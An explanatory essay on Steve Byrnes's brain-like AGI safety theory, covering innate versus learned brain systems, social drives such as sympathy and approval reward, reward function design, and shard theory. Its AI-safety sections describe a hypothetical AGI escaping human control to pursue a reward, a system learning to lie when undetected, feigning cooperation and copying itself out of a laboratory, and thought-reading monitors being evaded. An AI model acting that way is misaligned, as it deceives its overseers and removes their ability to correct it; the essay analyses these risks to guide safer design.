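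The Steering Subsystem isn't completely fixed. In mice, for example, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it has won many fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores a single number, whereas a part of the brain that learns from scratch may adjust millions of numbers.

### Why each subsystem has its own senses

A mouse should run from a dark shape that expands overhead, since the shape is probably a bird of prey. Because of the access problem, the genome can't connect the cortical neurons that learn to recognise such shapes to a circuit for running away, but it can connect a hardwired detector in the brainstem to that circuit.

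*Two subsystems* concludes that each subsystem generally needs its own sensory processing. For vision, the Learning Subsystem has the visual cortex and the Steering Subsystem has the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Taste is likewise processed in both the cortex and the brainstem. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats this duplication as clumsy design that evolution lacked the foresight to avoid. Byrnes says he would deliberately build both kinds of processing into an AGI, because innate reactions need detectors that stay the same for life, while a learner needs to pick up patterns such as the smell of one particular tree.

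Neuroscientists agree that the brain has both visual systems. Byrnes's account explains why it would have both, but their presence is weak evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, since a cortex with some innate content could also exist alongside a hardwired detector.

### Learning to flinch

Suppose a golfer often hears somebody shout "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits him in the face. He will soon start to flinch at the shout. Byrnes explains this in *The short-term predictor* with a circuit that has three kinds of connection:

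- Context signals carry anything that might help with the prediction, such as sounds, sights or the knowledge that he is playing golf.
- A supervisor signal provides the right answer a moment later. In this case it comes from the blow to the face.
- The output makes him flinch.

In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens its connections from whichever context signals tend to arrive about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal. This is supervised learning, which is usually faster than learning from reward because the supervisor signal indicates that the golfer should have flinched, not just that he did something wrong, which is all a negative reward would indicate.

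A hardwired flinch would work from birth, but only for cues the golfer's ancestors encountered. A predictor can also use cues he has learned, such as the low ceiling in a particular room.

Byrnes suggests that the cerebellum contains about 300,000 of these predictors, a number he gets by dividing its roughly 15 million output cells by 50, the approximate number per predictor in mice. Neuroscientists widely accept that the cerebellum does supervised learning. Byrnes proposes that it predicts other signals in the nervous system and sends them slightly early to make up for slow transmission. He found two older papers with similar theories, but calls his own version "just an idea". Some adults live independently without a cerebellum, so he doesn't think an error here would affect the rest of his account.

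### How a prediction can stand in for evidence

The flinch circuit looks only a fraction of a second ahead. To make longer predictions, Byrnes connects the predictor to the Steering Subsystem in a loop, so that its own later output can serve as the supervisor signal for its earlier output. In simplified form, the update is:

$$V(\text{before}) \leftarrow V(\text{before}) + \alpha\,\big(T - V(\text{before})\big)$$

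V is the predictor's output, α is the step size and T is the target. If the Steering Subsystem has its own evidence about what is happening, T equals R, the number its innate circuits produce. Byrnes calls this "override mode". Without such evidence, T equals V(now), the predictor's latest output, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode".

Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. The trip takes thirty seconds, during which he gets no warmer, so his brainstem receives no evidence that the plan is good. The Steering Subsystem defers to the predictor's positive estimate, and he keeps climbing. Once he has the sweater on, the warmth triggers an override, which corrects the estimate if it was too high or too low.

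In defer-to-predictor mode, the error is V(now) − V(before), which is the TD error when there is no reward and γ is 1. In override mode, R replaces the latest estimate, whereas TD learning adds the reward to it. Byrnes's predictor therefore learns to forecast the next override, not the total of all future reward, so mathematical results about TD values don't automatically apply to it.

The loop also allows a prediction to keep confirming itself. The psychiatrist David Burns recalls being afraid of heights when he was at school, until a teacher told him to stand on top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he went on to enjoy working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that the prediction of danger sustained itself because nothing around Burns changed, until an innate circuit shut down the draining state of alarm. That override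 created an error, which changed the prediction. This account explains why the fear ended suddenly, but a single remembered episode can't rule out other explanations.

Byrnes proposes that the brain can link a reward to much earlier events because a concept can stay active throughout the delay. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is present on the bus to the restaurant and again at the first bite, so a single good lunch can raise the value of being on the bus. In plain TD learning, value moves back only one step per trial. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need to take roughly ten million holidays before she could look forward to one a month in advance.

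### From a thought to a verdict

Byrnes proposes that the brain has many of these longer-term predictors running in parallel, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring regions. He calls them thought assessors because they respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what she senses. One might predict pain in her arm, another the release of the stress hormone cortisol, and another whether she is about to eat. The most important one predicts valence, the brain's overall assessment of whether the current thought is good or bad, and serves as the critic in an actor-critic system.

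The loop works roughly like this:

1. The cortex generates a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym".
2. The thought assessors predict what it implies for the body and for reward.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, for example about hunger or pain, and returns a verdict. It can also trigger bodily reactions, such as salivating.
4. A positive verdict keeps the thought active and, if the thought is a plan, leads to action. A negative one makes the cortex drop it and generate something else.
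5. When evidence arrives, the Steering Subsystem sends corrections to the assessors that were wrong.

An innate circuit needs only the assessors' outputs. Each output has a fixed meaning, such as "pain in the arm", because a fixed supervisor signal trains the assessor that produces it. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify which neurons represent the gym.

Byrnes thinks the corrections reach the striatum through dopamine neurons. If so, some of these neurons should carry errors about things other than reward. This resembles recent proposals that different dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of a task. However, the classic recordings with juice are evidence only for errors about reward.

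### From the first bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes uses *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cream cake, to show how someone could come to want a thing that no innate circuit recognises. Before he tries it, his cortex has learned, mostly by predicting what his senses will detect next, a model of the world that includes cakes and cafés. The concept of *prinsesstårta* has no particular value yet.

His brainstem does react to sweet, rich food, so the first bite triggers a positive override. The thought active in his cortex at that moment is something like "I'm eating *prinsesstårta*". The valence assessor had predicted a lower value, so the correction raises its estimate for thoughts that include this idea. Other assessors learn to associate the idea with a sweet taste and salivating.

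Later, he thinks of ordering one. This brings up the thought of eating it, because his model of the world connects the two. The assessor's estimate is therefore positive before he has tasted anything, and the Steering Subsystem defers to it, so he places the order. If he had just eaten a large meal, the innate circuits that register fullness could have made the verdict on the same thought less favourable.

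In principle, this arrangement could also explain why the rats suddenly wanted salt. If an assessor predicted a salty taste, the Steering Subsystem could re-evaluate that taste when sodium was low.

*Social agency*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, objects that the cake example doesn't involve much planning, because Byrnes has simply learned from other people to associate being hungry with ordering food. This is plausible for someone who orders cake every week. A test like the one with rats and lithium chloride could help separate the two explanations. If a customer got sick from the cake at a friend's house and then stopped ordering it, despite never having had a bad experience ordering, an association between hunger and ordering wouldn't explain the change. But even that result wouldn't show how far ahead people usually plan, or how much of their planning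 they copy from others.

Byrnes also thinks the brain's algorithms don't fundamentally distinguish between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. In both cases, a thought gets a high estimate and a favourable verdict.

### The empty slot in the source code

Byrnes expects that programmers could one day build a brain-like AGI by copying the principles of the Learning Subsystem, but they would then have to supply a Steering Subsystem. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his January 2026 announcement of the revised series, describes a slot in the source code for the reward function, where programmers can put anything they want. He argues that the wrong code would make the AGI indifferent to whether people live or die, and he says nobody knows what the right code would be.

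Byrnes expects programmers to start with whatever makes the system intelligent. An AGI would probably need a curiosity drive early in training, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people or language, since a system with curiosity alone might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. It wouldn't need the innate social drives behind human compassion, because sociopaths lack the usual ones and can still be highly intelligent. Nobody knows exactly how the brain implements those drives, and a programmer could get impressive results without them.

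Programmers would then add a reward for the task they care about, which in Byrnes's example is increasing a bank balance. This reward would work well at first, because a weak system can increase the balance only in ways its programmers expect. A more capable system could also take out loans or hack into the bank. If its programmers tried to stop it, it would have a reason to escape human control, even if it didn't hate anybody.

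Byrnes argues that programmers have an incentive to use the rewards that are easiest to write and most useful for a weak system, and he expects those rewards to fail in a capable one. This is a better argument than pointing out that most possible reward functions make no reference to human welfare, since programmers don't choose reward functions at random. Byrnes's argument depends on his claim that all motivation ultimately comes from the reward function. For example, a money-making AGI might learn to value honesty because honest dealing had been profitable, but that value could fade once dishonesty became more profitable.

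Programmers could instead try to find the concept of human welfare inside the trained network and attach reward to it directly. Byrnes supports research into how to read networks, but doubts that it would be enough for this. The network might contain millions of entries, some as hard to put into words as a good salesman's instincts. It would also keep learning after its release, so the programmers would have to pause and re-examine it repeatedly, while a less careful competitor could let its own system run without interruption.

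Jeff Hawkins, who also develops theories of the cortex, accepts a very similar division of the brain but doesn't think AGI poses a catastrophic risk. He argues that the cortex only learns a model of the world and has no goals. Byrnes replies that Hawkins expects future AGIs to also have a steering part, so the safety of a cortex by itself is irrelevant. This reply seems right, and it makes their disagreement much narrower than it first appears.

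Byrnes doesn't extend the argument to today's language models. He considers them and brain-like AGI "profoundly different algorithm classes" because language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing. The fact that chatbots usually follow instructions sensibly therefore doesn't reassure him about brain-like AGI.

### How much of this neuroscientists accept

Neuroscientists broadly agree that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits and that the cortex learns much of its content. They disagree about whether the cortex starts with any useful content. The arrangement of thought assessors that sometimes defer and sometimes override is largely Byrnes's own. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related, older idea, proposed by its writer in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

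Byrnes says most neuroscientists haven't explicitly asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He expects researchers in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, to agree with most of his answer. He complains that two prominent 2019 papers on learning and innateness, one by Anthony Zador and one by Blake Richards and 31 colleagues, discuss the brain as a whole without mentioning that the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem.

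Byrnes divides the brain by what each part does, not by when it evolved. His account may still remind some readers of the "triune brain", Paul MacLean's popular theory that evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Neuroscientists have discredited that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its layers. Byrnes calls it "rubbish" and rightly says his own account doesn't need its evolutionary story. He thinks early vertebrates had small versions of both subsystems. Even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to a region that learns and to one that produces innate responses.

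Psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum pose a more serious challenge, because they think evolution has given the mind specialised knowledge or abilities. Byrnes replies that different areas of the cortex look too similar to be separate innate programs, and that a single learning algorithm can do very different jobs when given different inputs. For example, engineers have used one type of network, the transformer, to generate text, images and music. Byrnes also cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eye, face, head or limb movements.

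Useful behaviour in newborns could then come from the brainstem. One reader doubted this for opossums, which are born after less than two weeks in the womb and must climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat. Byrnes points to a 1982 study of infant rats that apparently suckled normally after surgeons removed their cortex. The study supports his case, but the rats still had their striatum and cerebellum.

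Experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds to learn, so an ability seen at that age may have been learned. Byrnes uses these problems to question evidence for innate abilities, but the same problems make his own hypothesis hard to refute.

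Byrnes disagrees with researchers who describe evolution as "pretraining", which would mean that a baby's cortex starts with useful connections, much as engineers may start from a network already trained on something else. His main argument is that some circuits seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale. If the mixing is random, later neurons can't use the result until they have learned what it means. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells that do this kind of mixing, while the genome contains less than a gigabyte of information. Genetically identical fruit flies also have different connections in a similar circuit.

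A reader who studied cognitive science as an undergraduate accepted this for the cerebellum but not for the cortex. The reader pointed out that neighbouring cortical cells often respond to similar things and that the layers connect in specific ways. In animals whose eyelids researchers had sewn shut before they could see anything, neurons in the visual cortex still responded selectively to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this would still happen without retinal waves, bursts of activity that pass across the retina before the eyes open. The reader replied that blocking the waves seriously disrupts the cortex.

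Both sides can cite this result as support. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, and the cortex might use the waves as practice data. But if the genome produces that data, it can influence what the cortex knows before the animal sees anything, so "from scratch" is a rather misleading description.

Byrnes gets most of his confidence from having assumed for years that these parts of the brain learn from scratch, and repeatedly finding satisfying explanations for facts about psychology and neuroscience. That is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but he is judging his own explanations, and most of them concern facts he already knew. A surprising prediction confirmed by another laboratory would be much better evidence.

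Byrnes argues that his conclusions would hold even if evolution had hardwired some of the starting connections. Nearly all the information in an adult's cortex would still come from learning, he argues, and the genome still couldn't rely on what a particular neuron would come to represent. This is convincing if the exceptions are a few simple reflexes or a preference for lines at certain angles, but less so if the cortex starts with concepts such as another person's intentions. The genome could then attach reward to those concepts directly, and a programmer who copied the entire human reward function into a network without those concepts might get a system with very different values.

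## How innate social drives could produce concern for others

Suppose a woman feels bad when she hears that her friend Zoe has failed an exam. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit must have supplied some negative reward, but that circuit has no concept of Zoe, exams or friendship. Because of the access problem, the genome can't specify which cortical neurons represent "my friend is sad". The circuit can't respond to the sound of the news either. Byrnes notes that hearing "Xiu thinks you're cute" may affect someone very differently from hearing "Fang thinks you're cute", although the sensory data are similar.

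In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he sketches how the brain might solve this. He is very confident about the first steps, less confident about the later ones, and calls the specific social instincts he builds from them speculative.

### From a face to somebody else's feeling

The brain first has to detect people. Byrnes thinks the brainstem has crude innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. He thinks they all switch on one signal in the Steering Subsystem, and that this signal roughly means "I'm thinking about another person". He infers that the detectors exist because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else when they mate, fight or raise young. He doesn't know which neurons carry the common signal.

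These detectors work only when another person is present. To react to an absent friend, the brain needs a short-term predictor like the one that causes the golfer's flinch. The predictor learns which thoughts usually accompany the signal, and can later trigger the signal when the woman only thinks of Zoe.

What a predictor learns depends on what the person is thinking about at the time. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs past. If the daydream continued, the predictor would learn to associate the alarm with Taylor Swift. He proposes that an attention reflex prevents this by forcing the cortex to think about the spider, and that the predictor updates only while the reflex is active.

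A critic of the sketch objected that such a reflex isn't selective enough. The cortex might also be representing the corner where the spider appeared, the person standing nearby and the fabric of one's shirt, so those could become frightening too. Byrnes replied that attention shifts about ten times a second, so the spider will dominate when the update happens. That could be right, but it requires the correction to arrive within the right tenth of a second.

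The hardest step is getting from thinking about Zoe to representing what Zoe feels. The woman's cortex has learned models of bodily feelings such as stress, and normally these have to match the signals from her own body. Byrnes proposes that the "another person" signal turns her attention away from her body for a fraction of a second, so her models of feelings can settle on whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. If Zoe looks stressed, the model for stress becomes active.

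Innate circuits can't read that model directly, so Byrnes adds two predictors of physiological arousal, the body's state of alertness. One uses what the woman sees. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, it learns that Zoe's arrival means stress for the woman herself. The other uses her models of feelings and learns only while she is attending to her own body. It learns the almost trivial fact that the conscious feeling of arousal accompanies actual arousal. But it gives the same output when Zoe's stress activates the model. Because the "another person" signal is on at that moment, the Steering Subsystem can treat the output as information about Zoe.

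This is much less than people usually mean by empathy. The woman doesn't have to take Zoe's perspective, because a learned association between Zoe and stress is enough. The mechanism also works only for feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that fact, because it has innate signals for pain and arousal but none for saxophones.

### Friend or enemy

Knowing that Zoe is unhappy doesn't yet make her unhappiness bad. Byrnes adds an innate setting that is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and he uses the woman's own arousal as a measure of how much is at stake for her. In simplified form, the reward is:

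$$r = f \times a \times p$$

- p is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if she seems displeased.
- f is the friend-or-enemy setting.
- a is the brief jump in arousal that comes with noticing or thinking of her.

Suppose a neighbour and a boss both count as friends, with f at 1, and both seem upset, with p at −1. If the neighbour causes an arousal of 0.2 and the boss 0.8, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.8. If the boss is an enemy, with f at −1, her distress gives a reward of +0.8, which would explain spite. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

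Byrnes doesn't know how the brain sets f. He suggests that f moves towards "friend" for a particular person when thoughts of that person come with good things, such as food when one is hungry, but he expects many other circuits to affect f. This is a large gap, because f determines whether the circuit produces kindness or cruelty.

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

*Social drives 1*, which Byrnes published in November 2025, sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, based on the friend-or-enemy setting and on whether the other person is thinking about the person receiving the reward.

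| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

Sympathy reward is positive when a friend or admired person seems happy and negative when they seem to suffer. Byrnes uses it to explain why people help each other and, in part, why a principle like "prevent suffering" appeals to them.

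This account also predicts some bad behaviour. The woman can end the negative reward by helping Zoe, but she can end it more easily by thinking about something else. She can also persuade herself that Zoe is doing fine, is unimportant, is an enemy or isn't quite a person. Byrnes thinks all of this happens, and that the puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Even when sympathy leads someone to help, the help can be the wrong kind, such as slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy man's drink against his wishes.

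A woman gets positive approval reward when Zoe, a friend or someone she admires, seems to feel good about her or what she is doing, and negative approval reward when Zoe seems to feel bad about either. This needs no extra circuit. Byrnes thinks the brainstem detects eye contact, and when Zoe makes eye contact with the woman, Zoe is almost certainly thinking about her. The existing circuit is therefore most active when Zoe's feelings tend to be about the woman, so the woman learns to want Zoe to like her.

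The balance between the two drives could then vary from person to person. Someone who hardly reacts to distant voices but reacts reliably to eye contact would mostly learn to want approval. A person who notices everyone nearby but finds eye contact overwhelming would mostly learn sympathy. Byrnes thinks the second pattern fits many autistic people.

Approval reward is meant to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms, and whose norms they follow. A 13-year-old, for example, copies 17-year-olds because their opinion of him matters to him, and ignores 40-year-olds. If he imagines his friends admiring his baggy jeans, he gets a weaker version of the same reward, which Byrnes identifies with pride. Byrnes says he wouldn't be surprised if this happened 10,000 times a day in some people, though that number is a guess.

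On this account, people enforce norms for similar reasons. When the boy mocks a stranger's skinny jeans, he imagines his friends approving. A reader objected that this explains how punishment continues but not how it starts. Punishing liars makes someone look honest only if people already expect honest people to punish liars.

Byrnes answered with an example of two sisters who have to share a dinner. Alice wants pizza, and Beth argues for sushi. Because Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice's brain moves Beth towards "enemy" and Alice gets angry. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, and can then use anger to show what they value. The reader found this plausible, but the explanation again depends on how the friend-or-enemy setting changes.

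### How an unseen event can bring real reward

*Social drives 1* uses another spider example to explain why these drives don't stop when the other person leaves the room. A man sees a large spider and closes his eyes. The spider is still there, but his brainstem no longer detects it.

Suppose someone closes his eyes near a spider, and the thought "there's a spider near me" starts with a value of −0.8 because it resembles seeing one. If no negative reward follows, the prediction error is +0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the value rises to −0.4, then to −0.2, and he soon learns that closing his eyes makes him feel fine.

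Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because it also generalizes before it calculates the reward. A predictor that learned from visible spiders responds to the thought of a hidden one, and its output feeds into the reward function. The thought then brings a real negative reward each time, so its value stays low. The predictor doesn't unlearn the fear, because it updates only when there is a spider to attend to. *Reward Function Design* applies the same idea to people. We learn what others feel when we are with them, and we keep what we learned after they leave.

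This could explain why the woman keeps her promises for decades to her own disadvantage, which plain TD learning has trouble explaining. If the thought of breaking a promise makes her imagine her friends' disapproval, that thought is punished every time, even if nobody would find out. But the same mechanism also keeps mistakes, such as pity for a teddy bear, from being unlearned.

### Rewards that read the agent's thoughts

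Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Examples include a point for winning a game and a penalty when an inspector finds a lie. He says nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, with a few exceptions such as rewards for curiosity. The human reward for eating is more or less behaviorist too. Sympathy and approval reward are different because they depend on predictors that read the person's own thoughts. Byrnes compares these predictors to a crude form of interpretability, the attempt to read an AI system's internal states.

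Byrnes argues against behaviorist rewards in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), starting from the point that a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Suppose each lie earns an AI system a reward of 1, and each detected lie also brings a penalty of 5. If inspectors catch 30% of lies and the system can't predict which, a lie yields 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 on average, so the system learns not to lie. Once it can predict which lies they will miss, those lies yield +1 each, so it learns to lie when it won't be caught. Byrnes expects this to generalize to other kinds of rule-breaking. Eventually the system might pretend to cooperate while it looks for a chance to copy itself out of the laboratory.

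He compares this with a thought experiment about himself. An all-powerful being offers him a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. The aliens are too far away ever to affect him, and nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens would hurt as immediately as stubbing his toe. The AI system in the laboratory gets no such penalty when it considers an undetectable crime.

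The argument's clearest weakness is that it only works if the system can predict when it will be inspected. If it can't, random checks with heavy penalties keep the average value of lying negative. But Byrnes is worried about systems more capable than their overseers, and it is hard to guarantee that such systems can't predict the checks.

A reader commenting on the argument suggested closing the gap step by step: people would start with an AI they can supervise, use it to help supervise a slightly more capable one, and continue from there. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid counterargument and rewrote that part, though he rejects the plan for other reasons. The plan is a serious option, but an early system that hides its motives could pass the problem on to all the later ones.

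A system punished for lying might come to dislike lying in general, since "don't lie" is a simpler rule than "don't lie when they can check". Byrnes thinks continued training would remove this dislike, because undetected lies would still bring more reward. His argument is persuasive if the system tries such lies often enough to learn from them, but less so if an early dislike of lying means it rarely tries.

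The most damaging reply to Byrnes is that his alternative, a reward based on a system's thoughts, can also make mistakes, and a capable system could learn to think in ways that escape detection. In the example, a detector for dishonest thoughts is another inspector, and training would favour lies whose underlying thoughts don't look dishonest. Byrnes agrees that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards of this kind, so his case is stronger as a criticism of current reward functions than as support for a replacement.

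### What the evidence supports

The best animal evidence concerns separate parts of the hypothesis. Experimenters have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control grooming, attack and the need for company, which makes innate social circuits in that region likely. But as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has identified the neurons for his friend-or-enemy setting. He expects them to form two groups that inhibit each other, by analogy with the neurons for hunger and fullness.

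Byrnes also cites two experiments with rats. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. The second result looks like the friend-or-enemy setting, but Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit to explain it. For example, a happy rat might make a particular squeak that other rats find innately rewarding. He also found no evidence that rats make flexible plans to hurt a rat they dislike, so rodents may have only the half of the circuit that produces kindness.

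An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a rat learns that a light means a companion in another room is about to get a shock, and that pressing a lever prevents the shock. If only the squeaks matter, the rat should gradually stop pressing once it can no longer hear or smell the companion. If Byrnes is right, it should keep pressing for much longer, because the thought of the companion would keep producing negative reward.

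Studies of "social reward" rarely establish what exactly is rewarding or whether the reward is innate. If an animal works for access to a companion, something about company is rewarding, but that could be warmth, smell or play. If a person's striatum responded to praise much as it does to money, this would show that praise is rewarding, but not whether the reward is innate or learned. In infants, an area at the front of the cortex responds most strongly to faces that move, smile and look straight at them. This fits an early interest in being noticed, but Byrnes places his eye-contact detector in the brainstem, not the cortex.

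*Central Questions for Social Neuroscience Research*, a peer-reviewed article, still treats it as an open question whether any part of the brain is specifically social. Under Byrnes's hypothesis, the "another person" signal and the friend-or-enemy setting would be specifically social, but the predictors would learn in the same way as those for flinching or fear.

The most important human evidence comes from psychopathy. Byrnes suggests that its root is low physiological arousal. Since arousal multiplies the output of the circuit behind sympathy and approval reward, both would be weak, while hunger would be normal. He thinks this explains why psychopaths often try to get others to pity them. Most people dislike being pitied because it makes others admire them less, but somebody with little approval reward would see pity only as an effective way to get favours.

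The condition shows that intelligence doesn't require concern for others, but it doesn't show that a particular circuit has failed. For example, low arousal might also make punishment less upsetting, so that a child learns less from other people's anger.

One reader reported almost no empathic concern or guilt but a very strong need to be liked, which complicates Byrnes's account. Byrnes suggested, with little confidence, that she might not notice her guilt, or might have learned to avoid sympathy because it was too painful. Both are possible, but a theory that allows this many explanations can fit almost any personality. His prediction that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion is a more useful test. He hasn't checked it, and says it isn't a strong prediction.

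### What Byrnes has withdrawn

The third version of the sketch, from May 2026, is still a preprint, and Byrnes has abandoned much of the work that led to it. In June 2026, he added notes to an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, in which he tells readers that they probably shouldn't bother with it.

The post originally proposed that Beth admires Alice if the idea of Alice has a positive learned value in Beth's brain, just as the idea of a comfortable chair might. Byrnes now thinks innate circuits almost always produce some reward when Beth thinks about Alice. That reward overrides the learned value, so one can infer little about Beth's feelings from that value. The correct account presumably involves the friend-or-enemy setting, but he says the details are "still a mystery" to him.

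He had already dropped two other claims. One was that Beth would take up skateboarding because Alice's positive value spreads to whatever Alice does. He now thinks this effect would be temporary, because Beth would learn that skateboarding herself doesn't bring the same reward as watching Alice. The other was that people want approval mainly from those they admire. He now thinks the desire for approval depends on how much seems to be at stake, so a boss's praise can matter a lot to an employee who only mildly likes her.

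He deserves credit for marking these changes openly, but they came mostly from further reasoning and everyday examples, which had also made the earlier versions seem convincing. He says the theory needs experiments and maps of the brain's wiring, and he thinks a complete map of a mouse brain could be only years away.

### Designing a reward function on purpose

Byrnes wants researchers to treat the choice of reward function as its own field. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* claims that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximize it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how dopamine changes the cortex and striatum but mostly ignore how the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is rewarding. The new field would look for a reward function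 that makes an AGI care about people, or show that none exists.

One reader proposed searching for good reward functions in simulations with many agents. Byrnes replied that researchers first need a theory that narrows the options to a set containing some good ones. Trial and error could then help set the strength of each drive, which is hard to predict. But success in a simulation might not carry over to the real world, where an AGI could feel compassion for other AIs but none for humans.

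Byrnes has "strong concerns" that approval reward won't work in an AGI, although he knows of no proof that it can't, and he doesn't claim that human social drives are the answer. A reader pointed out that people find it hard to fool everyone around them and can't rewrite their own minds, while an AGI might be able to do both. Powerful people give another reason for concern because they often surround themselves with flatterers, which Byrnes attributes to approval reward in both groups. An AGI might also care as little about human opinions as people do about the opinions of birds.

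Even removing the unpleasant drives is complicated. A programmer could fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" so that the AGI never enjoyed anyone's suffering. But in Byrnes's circuit, an agent recognizes feelings in others using a predictor trained on its own feelings, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognize it in people. Byrnes reluctantly suspects that the AGI would need a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

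## Shard theory: values as contextual influences left by past reward

Shard theory takes most of its neuroscience from Byrnes, but it is mainly about reward's lasting effects on a learner. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the main statement of the theory in September 2022. They think that a person's learned values consist of many shards, which are separate influences on her decisions, and that each shard becomes active mainly in situations like those where it led to reward before.

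They make three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex learns from scratch, as in Byrnes's account. In their words, most of the brain's circuits are "mostly randomly initialized and not mostly genetically hard-coded".
- The brain does self-supervised learning, which means that it learns by predicting its own inputs. For example, it might guess what is at the edge of the visual field and then check by looking there.
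- The brain does reinforcement learning. Innate circuits, which Pope and Turner call "crude", respond to simple cues such as sugar on the tongue and strengthen the mental activity that came just before.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* argues that reward comes too rarely to teach a learner much about a complicated world, so the theory needs prediction as well as reward.

### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner give the example of a toddler and a juice pouch. At first she has only a few reflexes, such as grasping, and makes many random movements. If she happens to grab a pouch in front of her and gets some juice, the reward makes her more likely to grab the next pouch she sees.

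Meanwhile, she is learning by prediction that things continue to exist when she can't see them. One day the pouch is behind her, and she happens to turn around and see it, so she grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens both turning around and grabbing in situations where she believes there is juice behind her. Her behaviour now depends on her model of the world as well as on what she sees. Through many repetitions, the same process can teach her to walk to the kitchen and eventually to work out where the juice might be.

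The juice shard also affects the world model it relies on. A child who looks for juice spends more time around fridges and cupboards, so she gets more practice predicting what is in them. Better predictions make her searches more successful, which strengthens the shard.

TD learning would describe this child by the values she assigns to the kitchen door and the pouch. Shards usually aren't predictions of reward like these, a co-author of the main post told a reader who had suggested they were. A cake shard, for instance, is more like the habit "if I see cake, eat it", which exists because eating cake brought reward in the past. A shard is therefore closer to the actor in an actor-critic system than to the critic. This description fits the rats that kept pressing a lever out of habit better than it fits the less-trained rats.

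### Deciding what to strengthen

Credit assignment determines which of a person's recent thoughts and actions a reward will strengthen. Because of the access problem, innate circuits can't identify which thoughts helped produce the reward. *Shard Theory: An Overview* suggests they could instead follow a crude rule of strengthening all mental activity from the last 30 seconds except what was already going on before then.

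Suppose a baby cries and kicks her leg, her father brings a red lollipop, and she reaches for it and gets it into her mouth. The rule strengthens the crying, the kicking and the reaching. Crying and reaching often lead to sugar again, so they grow stronger, while kicking either fades or survives as a tic. The baby may also become attached to things that often come with sugar, such as red discs or her father's attention. The overview predicts that simple learners will acquire many such proxies for reward.

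In an example from CHAI, the reward from a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a friendship shard.

If credit assignment works like this, what someone is thinking about when a reward arrives affects what she comes to want. Turner imagines learning that a friend complimented something he wrote. If he thinks that it feels good because of the compliment, he becomes more likely to seek approval. If he were thinking about the writing instead, the reward would presumably strengthen his interest in writing well.

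### Bids and bargains

Pope and Turner say that active shards "bid" for plans. This is a metaphor for a learned influence on a planner that all the shards share, so a shard doesn't need to be able to plan. For example, if remembering the taste of juice has often led a child to choose plans that got her juice, reward will have made that memory more likely to come up at the right moment. The theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each one gets or how the planner combines them.

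One reader compared this to the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish that Stephan Guyenet describes in his book *The Hungry Brain*. Different regions of the lamprey's brain send the striatum signals for different actions, such as fleeing or mating. The striatum and the structures connected to it block every action by default, then release the one with the strongest signal. The comparison makes competition between influences more plausible, but it doesn't show that human values work the same way.

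Shards can also influence which rewards a person will get. Byrnes says people refuse to try an addictive drug because the plan has a low learned value. On the shard account, they refuse because they foresee that heroin would strengthen a desire for more heroin, at the expense of everything else they care about. The overview gives the less obvious example of a student who turns down a prestigious law career because she expects it to make her more selfish. It also describes drinkers who carefully avoid bars but binge once they are in one, because the alcohol shard becomes active there.

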